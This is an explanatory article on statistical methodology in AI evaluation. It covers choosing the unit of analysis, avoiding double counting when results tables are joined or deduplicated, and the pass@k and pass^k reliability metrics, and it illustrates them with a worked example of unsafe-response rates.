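# Units of Analysis in AI Evaluation: How Responses, Prompts and Models Are Counted and Reported

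## What an evaluation score counts

An AI evaluation tests how an AI model behaves. Testers give the model a set of questions, tasks or requests, collect its output and reduce the results to a number, such as the share of mathematics problems it solved or the share of dangerous requests it complied with. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and other people use them to judge which model is more capable or safer. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats evaluations as experiments and argues that the people who write about them have largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments. Part of that knowledge concerns what exactly a result counts.

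### The parts of an evaluation

The *model* is the system under test. A *prompt* is one test question, request or task (some papers say "item"), and a *response* is one output of the model to one prompt. A language model's output is normally partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a full answer the next. For this reason, testers often run each prompt several times. A *judge* then marks each response as right or wrong in a test of ability, or as safe or unsafe in a test of safety. The judge may be a person, a program that checks the response against an answer key, or a second language model. The *score* is whatever number the testers calculate from the marks.

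Responses are nested within prompts, and prompts within a test. A study that compares models repeats this structure for each model. Many tests have another layer between the prompts and the test. Miller counts 9,622 questions about only 588 passages in DROP, a reading test. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 250 problems translated into several languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. Safety tests usually group their prompts by kind of harm, but these groups are not always strictly nested, because one request can belong to two of them.

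### One set of responses, six rates

Suppose a tester gives one model four harmful prompts. Prompts A and B ask for help with fraud, and prompt C asks for help with a weapon. Prompt D concerns both, so the test lists it under both headings. The tester collects ten responses to each of A, B and C, and thirty to D. A judge marks each response as safe or unsafe.

| Prompt | Category | Responses | Unsafe responses | Unsafe share |
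|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fraud | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| B | Fraud | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| C | Weapons | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| D | Fraud and weapons | 30 | 24 | 80% |

The tester could use this table to report that the model is 25%, 27.5%, 40%, 45%, 56.7% or 75% unsafe. All six figures are calculated correctly from the same sixty responses and verdicts, but each uses a different counting rule. Later sections explain these rules, some of which are easier to defend than others. Much of the difference between the figures comes from prompt D, which has the highest unsafe share, has three times as many responses as any other prompt, and belongs to two categories. A reader who sees only "unsafe rate: 25%" in one document and "unsafe rate: 75%" in another cannot tell that both describe the same model and the same test.

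### Unit, grain and target

The *unit of analysis* is what a reported rate or average counts: a response, a prompt, a group of prompts or a model. Readers can look for it by trying to complete the phrase "75% of". If the report doesn't name the unit, they have to guess it.

The *grain* of a table is what one row stands for. The table above has one row per prompt. The log behind it would have one row per response, sixty in all, and a public leaderboard typically has one row per model. The grain can differ from the unit of analysis. An analyst can start with sixty response rows and report a rate over four prompts, as long as the conversion is deliberate. Errors arise when someone averages a table's rows without checking what each row stands for.

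The *target quantity*, which statisticians call the estimand, is what testers want the score to estimate. Testers are usually interested in more than prompts A to D themselves. They may want to know how the model handles requests of this kind in general. They may want to know the share of real users' requests that will get an unsafe answer, in which case common requests should count more than rare ones. Or they may worry about a persistent person who asks again and again, in which case even one unsafe response in thirty matters. A unit that suits one of these aims can be quite wrong for another.

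Miller takes the general reading and makes it precise. Suppose that the questions in a test came at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The score on question *i* is then

s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the model's average score on that question over endless repetitions, and ε_i is the luck of the particular response. The target is μ, the mean of x over the whole super-population, and the average score over the questions in the test is an estimate of it. Chance enters twice, through the questions that happened to get into the test and through the responses that the model happened to give. Asking prompt D another thousand times would pin down the model's behaviour on D very closely. It would give no information about the requests that the tester never tried.

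The random draw is an idealisation, since test writers mostly compose or collect their questions and have no master list to draw from. But any claim that goes beyond the questions in the test requires some assumption like this, and Miller's has the merit of being explicit.

### Independence and the standard error

Two results are *independent* if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Whether responses to the same prompt are independent depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. The thirty responses to prompt D may well be independent if the aim is to measure how the model responds to D alone, like thirty tosses of one bent coin. They are not independent if the aim is to measure how it responds to harmful requests in general, because they all share whatever feature of D gets past the model's refusals. One unsafe response to D is therefore good reason to expect the next to be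 unsafe too.

The *standard error* measures how far a score would typically fall from its target if testers repeated the evaluation with a new sample. For yes-or-no results, Miller gives the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of independent results. With p at 50%, a hundred results give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and four hundred give 2.5. Researchers often also report a 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Miller warns that when each question has several answers, calculating the standard error over all the pooled answers violates the formula's assumption that results are independent.

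### A wrong number and a false certainty

Mistakes about the unit cause two kinds of problem, and medical statisticians have described both. One kind affects the score itself. Altman and Bland (1997), in *Units of analysis*, repeat a remark about a trial whose results seemed to show that after a year 22% of the patients, but only 16% of the legs, had "expired". If every patient had contributed two legs to the data, the percentages would have matched. They differed because the patients who died had contributed fewer legs on average than the survivors, so counting legs gave deaths less weight.

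The number of measurements can also be informative. Altman and Bland note that doctors may repeat an ultrasound scan in pregnancy only when something worries them, and that a patient with two hospital admissions for a deadly condition must have survived the first. An average over scans or admissions therefore gives extra weight to unusual patients. Similarly, if the tester collected twenty of the thirty responses to prompt D because the first ten looked alarming, any average over responses gives extra weight to the prompts that caused alarm.

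False certainty makes a score look more precise than it is without changing the score itself. In a trial that compared two drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, an analysis of 3,944 observations produced a P value of 0.00000001, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference between equally good drugs. But the observations came from 58 patients, an average of 68 each, and were analysed as though each came from a different person. This mistake was not unusual, according to Altman and Bland, who cite a review of 196 trials of similar drugs that found the wrong unit of analysis in 63% of the reports. They see nothing wrong with taking many measurements per patient, which can make a study more powerful.

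If the tester multiplies every count in the table by a hundred, so that D has 2,400 unsafe responses out of 3,000, all six rates stay the same. A standard error that treats responses as independent shrinks to a tenth of its former size, although the test still contains four prompts.

Averaging over the wrong unit and understating the uncertainty are separate faults, and correcting one does not correct the other. When every prompt has the same number of responses, the average over responses equals the average over prompts, but the uncertainty is still understated. Clustered standard errors, which allow for results that resemble each other, can give an accurate margin of error even for a score that averages over the wrong unit.

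### Where the ideas come from

Several disciplines met these problems independently and gave them different names. In psychology the standard reference is Herbert Clark's 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Psychologists who study language show people a few dozen words and then draw conclusions about words in general. Their statistics treated the participants as a sample of people but treated the words as fixed, as if no others existed, even though the words were a sample too. The recent tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* makes the same point about all test materials, which are only some of those the researcher could have shown and wants to draw conclusions about.

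Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that tests which allow for variation in only people or only words can, in extreme cases, give false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Schuurman (2011) presents a real case, in which an effect of repetition was significant when the analysis treated only participants as a sample, marginal when it treated only the test items as one, and nowhere near significant (p = .195) in a test that allowed for both. Schuurman also reports an objection from later work by Raaijmakers that much of the bias goes away, and the simple analysis is adequate, if experimenters carefully match or rotate their items across the conditions they compare. Comparing two models on identical prompts gives some of this protection, but a single model's unsafe rate has none because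 there is no second condition to balance against. *The generalizability crisis* argues that the problem persists in psychology, where few researchers treat stimuli, tasks or research sites as samples, even when they clearly mean to generalise over them.

Ecologists call a related mistake pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984) coined the term in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* for testing an effect against a measure of random variation that does not fit the hypothesis. One of Hurlbert's examples asks whether maple leaves rot faster on a lake bed at a depth of one metre or of ten. A researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, waits a month and finds a significant difference. The test is legitimate evidence that the two spots differ, but not that the two depths do, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. The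 researcher has to spread the bags along each depth to test its effect, since the locations are the experimental units and the bags are closer to measuring instruments. Thirty responses to prompt D are likewise repeated measurements of a single prompt.

Hurlbert checked 176 experimental studies published from 1960 on and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. More than 610 publications had cited the paper by the time Hurlbert published *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (1993). Schank disputes the diagnosis in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, arguing that the worries about dependent samples and about hypotheses broader than the sample both rest on misunderstandings of statistical inference. This dispute is about what a significance test can support, so it doesn't affect the six rates from the four-prompt table, which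 differ before anyone runs a test.

Medicine's term, the unit-of-analysis error, also dates from 1984. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical research, trace it to a paper by Whiting-O'Keefe and colleagues. Some trials assign whole schools, villages or medical practices to a treatment instead of individuals. People in the same group tend to respond alike, so counting each person as a separate assignment makes confidence intervals too narrow and can show an effect where none exists. Higgins and colleagues add that the same error can arise when researchers examine several teeth in one participant or observe one participant repeatedly. These cases are more like collecting several responses from one prompt.

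These ideas have since reached research on language models. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) tells researchers to define the unit of analysis before an experiment and report it afterwards. Lin also lists pseudoreplication among the common failures in analysis.

"Grain" comes from the design of data warehouses, the large databases in which companies keep records for later analysis. TDWI (2026) credits the concept to the methods of Ralph Kimball. A fact table holds measurements, and its grain is what one row represents, such as a line on a shop receipt or a boarding pass. Kimball Group requires designers to declare the grain before they choose anything else about the table, and forbids mixing grains within a table. An article from Kimball Group (2003) calls failure to declare the grain by far the most frequent error in thousands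 of student designs. In its example, each row of a table is one line of a doctor's bill. The row should hold the amount for that line but not the patient's total for the year so far, though accurate and seemingly useful, because anyone who adds up the column will count the same money repeatedly. An analyst of test results can make this mistake by writing a model's overall unsafe rate beside each of its responses, or by joining two tables in a way that multiplies the rows.

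## How results are stored and how rows multiply

Testers run a model on a test with a program called a *harness*, which writes the results to files. Analysts then load the files into tables, convert them to other formats and combine them with other results. Each step can change what a row stands for.

### What one record holds

Inspect, the harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), writes a log each time it runs a test on a model. The log contains the overall results and a list of samples, Inspect's term for individual attempts at a prompt. If the tester asks for four *epochs*, or passes through the test, each prompt appears in the log four times, as a screenshot in UK AISI's *Log Viewer* shows. To find a particular sample, an analyst therefore needs either its unique identifier or both the prompt's id and the epoch number. Columns that together pick out exactly one row, as the prompt's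 id and epoch number do here, are called the table's *key*. According to UK AISI's *inspect ai.log*, the epoch defaults to 1, so a request that gives only the prompt's id returns only the first attempt.

UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes how Inspect can turn the same logs into tables with one row per log, per sample, per message or per event. In its example, nine logs contain 408 samples. Analysts can also copy columns from the log table into the sample table, which is convenient for plotting, but a log's overall score would then appear once for every sample in that log.

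HELM, from Stanford University, splits each run across several files. One holds the prompts and outputs, another holds the scores for each prompt, and an optional third holds the averages. The lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, writes a file of results per task and adds a file of individual prompts only if the tester turns on that option.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for bringing such results together, with converters for these three harnesses and a public repository. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results. The format's basic unit is the *aggregate record*, which describes one run of one model and lists a result for each metric, meaning each rule for turning responses into a number. An optional companion file holds *instance-level records*, each about one prompt in that run. Each instance-level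 record identifies the run, the prompt and, optionally, one metric's result. A prompt that counts towards two metrics should get two rows, so sixty responses scored on two metrics would fill 120 rows.

The instance-level format handles repeated attempts less well. It has no top-level field for the epoch number, though the converter for Inspect preserves it. For tasks with free-text answers, the converter for lm-evaluation-harness takes the text of the first response only. Original logs can also contain fewer outputs than the settings specify. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, HELM's official settings specify five outputs per prompt, but Batzner and colleagues found that the official file stores only one. The scores that should reflect five attempts are identical to the scores for a single attempt.

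OpenEval, another public repository, organizes its data by prompt instead of by run. It calls a prompt an *item*, and each item contains the responses that all models gave to it. Each response contains one model description and one or more scores. In an example from OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation*, an item's identifier consists of the name of the *benchmark* (a standard test that many testers use), the time of upload and a number. The response's identifier repeats all of this and adds the model's name and another number, which makes it easy to trace the response back to its prompt. But since the upload time is part of the identifier, a second upload of the same question would presumably look like a new item.

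| Format | Record | What one record stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Log | One run of one test on one model |
| Inspect | Sample | One attempt at one prompt |
| HELM | Per-instance statistics | One prompt's scores in one run |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Results entry | One task's scores in one run |
| Every Eval Ever | Aggregate record | One run of one model, with one or more results |
| Every Eval Ever | Instance-level record | One prompt's outcome, on one metric if there are several |
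| OpenEval | Item | One prompt, with every model's responses inside it |
| OpenEval | Response | One output of one model, with one or more scores |

### Joining responses to categories

Suppose the tester with the four harmful prompts wants separate unsafe rates for fraud and weapons. The responses are in a table of sixty rows. The categories are in a second table of five rows, with prompts A, B and D under fraud and prompts C and D under weapons. *Joining* the tables on the prompt produces a row for every matching pair of response and category.

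Each response to A, B or C has one match in the category table, so these 30 responses still fill 30 rows. Each of the 30 responses to D has two matches, so they fill 60 rows, and the joined table has 90 rows in total. The 24 unsafe responses to D fill 48 rows and the 3 unsafe responses to B and C fill 3, which makes 51 unsafe rows. The join therefore raises the unsafe rate from 45% (27 of 60) to 56.7% (51 of 90), although the responses and verdicts have not changed.

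This error is easy to miss because the joined table gives the correct unsafe rate for the responses in each category. Fraud has 50 rows, of which 25 (50%) are unsafe, and weapons has 40 rows, of which 26 (65%) are unsafe. Only the total is wrong, because it counts responses that belong to both categories twice.

The size and direction of the error depend on which prompts have several categories. If D had been the safest prompt, the same join would have lowered the rate. The rate would have stayed at 45% if every prompt had belonged to two categories, but the table would have grown to 120 rows, and the usual standard error, already too small here, would have shrunk further.

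An incomplete key can distort the results more. Suppose a second judge marks the same sixty responses, and the analyst matches the two sets of verdicts by prompt but forgets the attempt number. This pairs each of the first judge's ten verdicts on A with all ten of the second judge's, which makes 100 rows. B and C also make 100 rows each, and D makes 900. The first judge's unsafe rate in this table of 1,200 rows is 62.5%, because each prompt now counts in proportion to the square of its number of responses.

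### Summary rows among their components

Some tables contain duplicates even before they are joined to other tables. Leaderboards often list an overall score beside the scores used to calculate it, and a program that copies the page will store them all as the same kind of result. The RewardBench leaderboard, the source for one of Every Eval Ever's converters, lists an overall score next to scores for chat, safety and reasoning. Another source, the company Artificial Analysis, publishes composite indices along with individual benchmark scores.

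Reviewers of the format, a project of the EvalEval research coalition, have complained about this. EvalEval's *Review summary* collects 79 open comments. One commenter points out that "Mean win rate" in HELM results has the same structure as the real benchmarks below it, so the commenter's software has to rely on guesswork to tell them apart. Another asks whether every result in an aggregate record is already an aggregate. A third replies with the example of Global MMLU Lite, a knowledge test in several languages. Its records include a score for each language and a score across all of them, with no clean way to distinguish the two kinds.

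The harm depends on what the analyst does with the rows. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a system for presenting evaluation results that draws on Every Eval Ever, gives the example of a HELM record for GPT-4o with a "Mean score" of 0.634 and scores on five benchmarks. According to its description, "Mean score" is the mean of the other scores, so averaging all six gives 0.634 again. But the analyst would report six results instead of five, with less spread than the five benchmark scores have. Including "Mean win rate" can also distort the average itself, because it measures how often a model beats other models and so depends on which models it is compared with.

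The error is larger for totals of counts. A summary of the running example might list 50 responses for fraud, 40 for weapons and 60 for "all". Adding up that column gives 150 responses instead of 60.

### One run entered twice, one model under two names

Interrupted runs are a common source of duplicates. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that when a tester retries a failed run, Inspect writes a new log, keeps the old one and tries to reuse the samples that the first run completed. Suppose a run stopped after all the responses to A, B and C, and the retry added the 30 responses to D. The old log has 30 samples and the new one has 60. An analyst who loads both gets 90 rows, as in the category join, but only 30 are unsafe, so the rate falls to 33.3%. Both logs have the same task identifier, which helps analysts find such pairs. UK AISI also advises checking that a log's status is "success" before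 analysing it.

Public repositories are harder to clean because the copies may come from different people. More than 70% of the evaluation runs in Every Eval Ever come through alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, and papers often reprint earlier scores for comparison. The identifier that links Every Eval Ever's two kinds of record doesn't help identify copies, because its recommended form includes the record's creation time. According to one comment in EvalEval's review, the same record submitted twice would have two different times and could leave redundant copies.

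Inconsistent model names cause the opposite problem by splitting results that belong together. In a ranking by Batzner and colleagues of the most frequently evaluated models, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" is seventh with 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is eighth with 604. Together they would have 1,214 runs and rank second, just ahead of GPT-4 with 1,211.

Batzner and colleagues give each run in the repository its own long random identifier and store whatever is known about the run. They decided against having the repository remove records as duplicates when they agree on the model, the benchmark and the settings, because they don't assume that any fixed list of settings is enough to identify an evaluation. Many published records omit settings that matter. Models also respond partly at random, so two runs with identical settings may be real repetitions, which an analyst would want to keep.

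The main example in Every Eval Ever is LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU under HELM and 48.8 under lm-evaluation-harness. Keeping only one result per model and benchmark would have discarded one of these scores and hidden the disagreement, so Every Eval Ever keeps both. Its checking software warns about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them. Contributors can't overwrite an accepted record. To correct one, they add a new record, which creates another row, and mark the old one as superseded.

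Keeping duplicates is a sensible policy for an archive, because analysts can drop them later but can't recover results the archive has discarded. However, nobody should average the repository's results as they stand. Batzner and colleagues list this as a limitation of their design and plan to publish tools for common ways of removing duplicates.

### Different things under one identifier

Rows can also disappear, or be matched with the wrong rows, when different things share an identifier. EvalEval records a case, since closed, in which Every Eval Ever's software generated the same file name for arc_easy and arc_challenge, the two parts of a science test for language models. When file names match, the second set of results can overwrite the first, leaving no duplicate for the analyst to notice.

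Batzner and colleagues found a more deceptive case when they reran HELM benchmarks and compared their results with the official ones. For Entity-Matching, which tests whether a model can tell if two product listings describe the same product, both sets of results had 1,000 prompts with matching identifiers, but none of the prompts were the same. HELM had numbered the prompts by position after drawing them from a larger table, and a newer version of a data-processing library had put that table in a different order. Joining the results on the identifiers would have produced exactly 1,000 rows, each comparing a model's answers to two unrelated questions.

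The researchers noticed because they matched prompts by a *hash*, a short code calculated from the text of the prompt and its reference answer. In practice, different texts have different hashes. Inspect's automatic numbering has a similar weakness, because the numbers can point to different prompts if a tester shuffles the data between a run and its retry. UK AISI therefore recommends giving each prompt an explicit identifier.

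Metrics can share a name too. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. The calculation divides the model's total error L on the text by the number of units N and raises e to the result:

perplexity = e^(L/N)

Some programs calculate perplexity per word, while others calculate it per token, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Batzner and colleagues report that the same total error gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A table that labels both figures "perplexity" makes one model look like two models of different quality.

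### A path for every score

Reuel and colleagues try to prevent several of these confusions by giving every score a place in a hierarchy of five levels:

- A *family* groups related benchmarks, such as the variants of MMLU.
- A *composite* combines several benchmarks under one heading, as the Artificial Analysis index does. Not every benchmark belongs to one.
- A *benchmark* is a single test with its own data and scoring method.
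- A *split* is a part of a benchmark, such as the algebra problems in a mathematics test.
- A *metric* is the scoring rule, such as accuracy.

In their example, GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH". The full path gives the source (Artificial Analysis), the benchmark (MATH-500), the split (advanced mathematics) and the metric (accuracy). Scores that share only the label "MATH" have different paths, so software can keep them apart. The two parts of the ARC science test would also have different paths. The system marks HELM's "Mean score" as a summary, so it remains visible but is left out of overall averages.

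The system has to recognise names before it can assign a path. It removes differences in capitals and punctuation, looks up known aliases and strips a short list of endings. It files "openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20" under GPT-4o but keeps the date so that readers can tell versions apart. Reuel and colleagues checked random samples of 200 names of each type by hand and found that the system had correctly matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. They had refined the rules on the same collection of data, so accuracy on new names may be lower. Matching errors can merge two benchmarks or split one in two, which the hierarchy is meant to prevent.

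The hierarchy doesn't solve the problem of prompt D. Its lowest level of content is the split, so it can't record that one prompt belongs to two splits. Composites can overlap too. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, is part of both HELM Capabilities and a Hugging Face leaderboard, so averaging the two composites would count it twice.

### Publishing the results for each prompt

A reader who sees only a published rate of 56.7% can't tell that a join produced it. With *item-level data*, meaning the result for each prompt, the reader could check in minutes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the paper behind OpenEval, argues that evaluators should publish such data by default, including the questions, test conditions, responses and scores. Every evaluation already produces this data, but most evaluators discard it once they have an overall score.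 The paper reports that OpenEval contains more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items.

The paper is mainly about whether tests measure what they claim to, and one of its analyses shows how much an overall score can hide. The researchers looked at part of bAbI, a test of simple deduction, for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Models' scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals they tend to name, as well as on their ability to deduce.

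One objection to releasing item-level data is that the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall the answers instead of working them out. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can only filter out test questions they know about, and that per-item results help outsiders investigate suspected leaks. It also suggests holding back some of the questions, restricting access to registered researchers, or waiting for a fixed period before release. These replies are only partly convincing, because filtering depends on developers being willing to do it, and the paper accepts that its safeguards are unproven in practice.

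Readers can still check how a score was counted if the questions stay secret. A table with an anonymous code for each prompt, its categories, the attempt number and the verdict would be enough to reproduce all six rates in the running example. Readers couldn't have found the problem with bAbI from such a table, though, because the researchers explained it by looking at the answers.

The other objection is cost. Evaluators already have the responses, so they need not run the models again, but somebody must convert, check and upload the files, and somebody must pay for a shared archive every year. However, repeating the work also costs money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results in their repository would cost between about $4,000 and $370,000. The upper figure, which IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* also quotes, assumes an expensive model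 and a second model as judge.

That cost estimate depends on what counts as one result. It treats about 230,000 results as separate runs of 1,000 questions each. The repository contains summary rows and probably some repeated entries, so the number of separate runs is likely smaller. But the estimate leaves out repeated attempts and the extra expense of testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, so the true cost could still be higher.

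### Checks before and after a join

Most of these errors are easy to catch with a few counts. The first step is to write down the key of each table and confirm that no two rows share it. In the running example, the key of the responses table is the run, prompt and attempt number, so its sixty rows should contain sixty different combinations. The key of the categories table is the prompt together with the category. A prompt can therefore appear twice in that table, so a join on the prompt alone may duplicate rows.

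It then helps to compare the number of rows with the number of distinct responses and distinct prompts, before and after each join:

| Table | Rows | Distinct responses | Distinct prompts | Unsafe rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 60 | 60 | 4 | 27 |
| Responses joined to categories | 90 | 60 | 4 | 51 |

The rows have increased by half while the number of responses and prompts has stayed the same, so the join has duplicated rows. A fall in the number of distinct prompts would have meant that the join had dropped prompts without a category. These counts would not have revealed the fault in Entity-Matching, where all the numbers matched. When two tables come from different runs, the analyst also has to compare the prompts' text or hashes.

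The safest order is to aggregate first and join afterwards. The analyst calculates the unsafe share for each prompt, which gives a table of four rows: 0%, 10%, 20% and 80%. Any overall figure should come from this table, where the average is 27.5%. Joining it to the categories gives five rows, which are suitable for comparing fraud with weapons but not for calculating an overall average, because D appears twice and would raise the average to 38%.

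## From several responses to one score for a prompt

Giving each prompt a single score before combining results across prompts prevents double counting, but the tester still has to decide how to turn several responses into that score. The obvious choice is the share of responses that are unsafe. The tester could also record whether most, any or all of the responses were unsafe.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Average over prompts |
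|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean: share of responses that are unsafe | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.5% |
| Majority: 1 if more than half are unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| At least one: 1 if any response is unsafe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Every time: 1 if all responses are unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Every prompt has the same weight in the last column, so the rates differ only because of how each prompt's responses are combined into one score. The percentages also mean different things. The 75% is the share of prompts that got at least one unsafe response, which was three of the four. The 27.5% is the chance of getting an unsafe response by picking one of the four prompts at random and then one of its responses at random.

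The majority rule discards a lot of information. Prompt C's responses were unsafe 20% of the time, but it scores the same as A, and it would still score the same at 49%. But a few mistakes by the judge rarely change the result.

Counting prompts with at least one unsafe response also shows how many got a safe response every time. Here, three of the four prompts got at least one unsafe response, so only one got a safe response every time. The score under an "at least one" rule depends on which outcome the tester records as a success. If "unsafe" is the success, three prompts meet the rule and the model looks 75% unsafe. If "safe" is the success, the model looks 100% safe because all four prompts meet the rule, including D, which got six safe responses.

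### pass@k and pass^k

Whether a prompt produces at least one unsafe response depends partly on how many responses the tester collects. D had thirty chances to produce one, while the other prompts had ten each. The usual remedy is to fix a number of tries, k, and estimate the probability of at least one unsafe response in k tries.

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs. Their test, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks. Earlier researchers had generated k programs per problem and counted the problems with at least one correct program, but this gives noisy results. Chen and colleagues instead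 generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then averaged over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that k responses, drawn at random from those collected, include no success. For prompt B, with one unsafe response in ten, the chance of at least one unsafe response in five tries is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. This makes sense, since half of all possible sets of five include the one unsafe response.

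A simpler method is to calculate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k from the observed success rate c/n, but Chen and colleagues warn that this is biased. Suppose, for example, that a model solves a problem half the time and the tester collects two attempts. The true chance of at least one success in two tries is 75%. The tester will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time, and two successes a quarter of the time. The simpler method scores these outcomes as 0%, 75% and 100%, which averages out to 62.5%. The formula above scores them as 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages out to the correct 75%.

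*pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k tries succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for a test in which AI agents handle customer-service requests from a simulated user. They reasoned that repeated tries are useful for discovering a solution to a programming problem, while a customer-service agent has to be reliable. The estimate for each task is

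pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

which is the share of all possible sets of k responses that contain only successes. When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, the mean. In the running example, with an unsafe response as the "success", the two measures move apart as k grows:

| Tries (k) | At least one unsafe | All unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 56.9% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 1.6% |

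The last figure is above zero because 24 of D's 30 responses are unsafe, so a set of ten drawn from the 30 is occasionally all unsafe. The table can't go beyond ten tries because three of the prompts have only ten responses.

Both formulas assume that the sequence of the tries makes no difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds only when earlier tries leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Once an agent has cancelled an order, it can't be tested on cancelling it again until someone restores the order.

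### Why the average rate is not enough

Suppose each response to a prompt has the same chance p of being unsafe, and the responses are independent. The chance that one response is safe is 1 − p. The chance that K responses in a row are all safe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times, or (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one unsafe response is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^K

This grows quickly even when p is small. At p = 1%, ninety tries give a chance of about 60%.

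In this formula, p is the probability of an unsafe response to a single prompt, not the average unsafe rate across a test. Suppose two tests each have an average unsafe rate of 10% per response. In the first, every prompt has p = 0.1, so ten tries produce at least one unsafe response for 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, of prompts. In the second, one prompt in ten always gets an unsafe response and the rest never do, so any number of tries produces an unsafe response for 10% of prompts.

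These two tests are the extremes. With an average of 10%, the rate for ten tries must lie between 10% and 65%, depending on how the risk is spread over the prompts. Putting the average into the formula always gives the upper limit. Three HumanEval problems that Chen and colleagues print as examples show how large the error can be. On a single try, Codex had a 90% chance of solving the first, 17% for the second and 0.5% for the third. The average is 35.8%, from which the formula predicts a 98.8% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Applying the formula to each problem and then averaging gives 63.1%, because even ten tries rarely solve the third problem.

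A spread in difficulty across tasks has the opposite effect when the score counts only tasks completed on every try, because it raises the score. In Yao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed about 2% of them on all eight tries. It actually completed about 25%, so it must have completed some tasks almost every time.

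Newer results show that the choice of rule can change which model looks better. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing refunds and changing bookings. They ran each task twenty times, restoring the databases before every attempt. Claude Opus 5 had the highest mean success rate, 66.5%, and succeeded all twenty times on 47.5% of tasks. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%. It succeeded at least once on 93.9% of tasks but all twenty times on only 17.6%.

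GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, almost the same as Kimi-K3, and came fifth among the models that Li and colleagues had not trained further themselves. It came second for success on all twenty attempts. The published standard errors imply that its success rates on individual tasks had a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points, against about 35 for Kimi-K3. This helps explain its higher rank, because its success rates tended to be closer to 0% or 100% and fewer of its successes were due to chance.

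When outcomes don't vary between attempts, every rule gives the same score. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, GPT-6 Astra's rate for at least one success in three attempts equalled its rate for three successes in three. GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent on another group of 48 tasks, with rates of 54.2% and 31.2%, so eleven of those tasks had mixed results.

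Observed rates also exaggerate how much prompts differ. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that tasks with the same chance of success will still show different results after a limited number of attempts. Prompts B and C, with one and two unsafe responses in ten, could easily have the same underlying p.

### The options in Inspect

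Inspect, UK AISI's test harness, applies these rules through settings called *reducers*, which combine the scores from several epochs into one score per prompt. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains that this happens before Inspect combines the prompts. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists the options:

| Reducer | Score for one prompt |
|---|---|
| mean (the default) | Average of all its scores |
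| median | Middle score |
| mode | Most common score |
| majority | The score that more than half of the responses received, or no score |
| max | Highest score, so 1 if any response succeeded |
| pass_at_k | Estimated chance of at least one success in k tries |
| pass_k_k | Estimated chance of success in all k tries |
| at_least_k | 1 if at least k responses succeeded, otherwise 0 |

The second k in pass_k_k stands for a number, so pass_k_5 is the chance of five successes in five tries. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* gives the same formula for pass_k_k as Yao and colleagues do.

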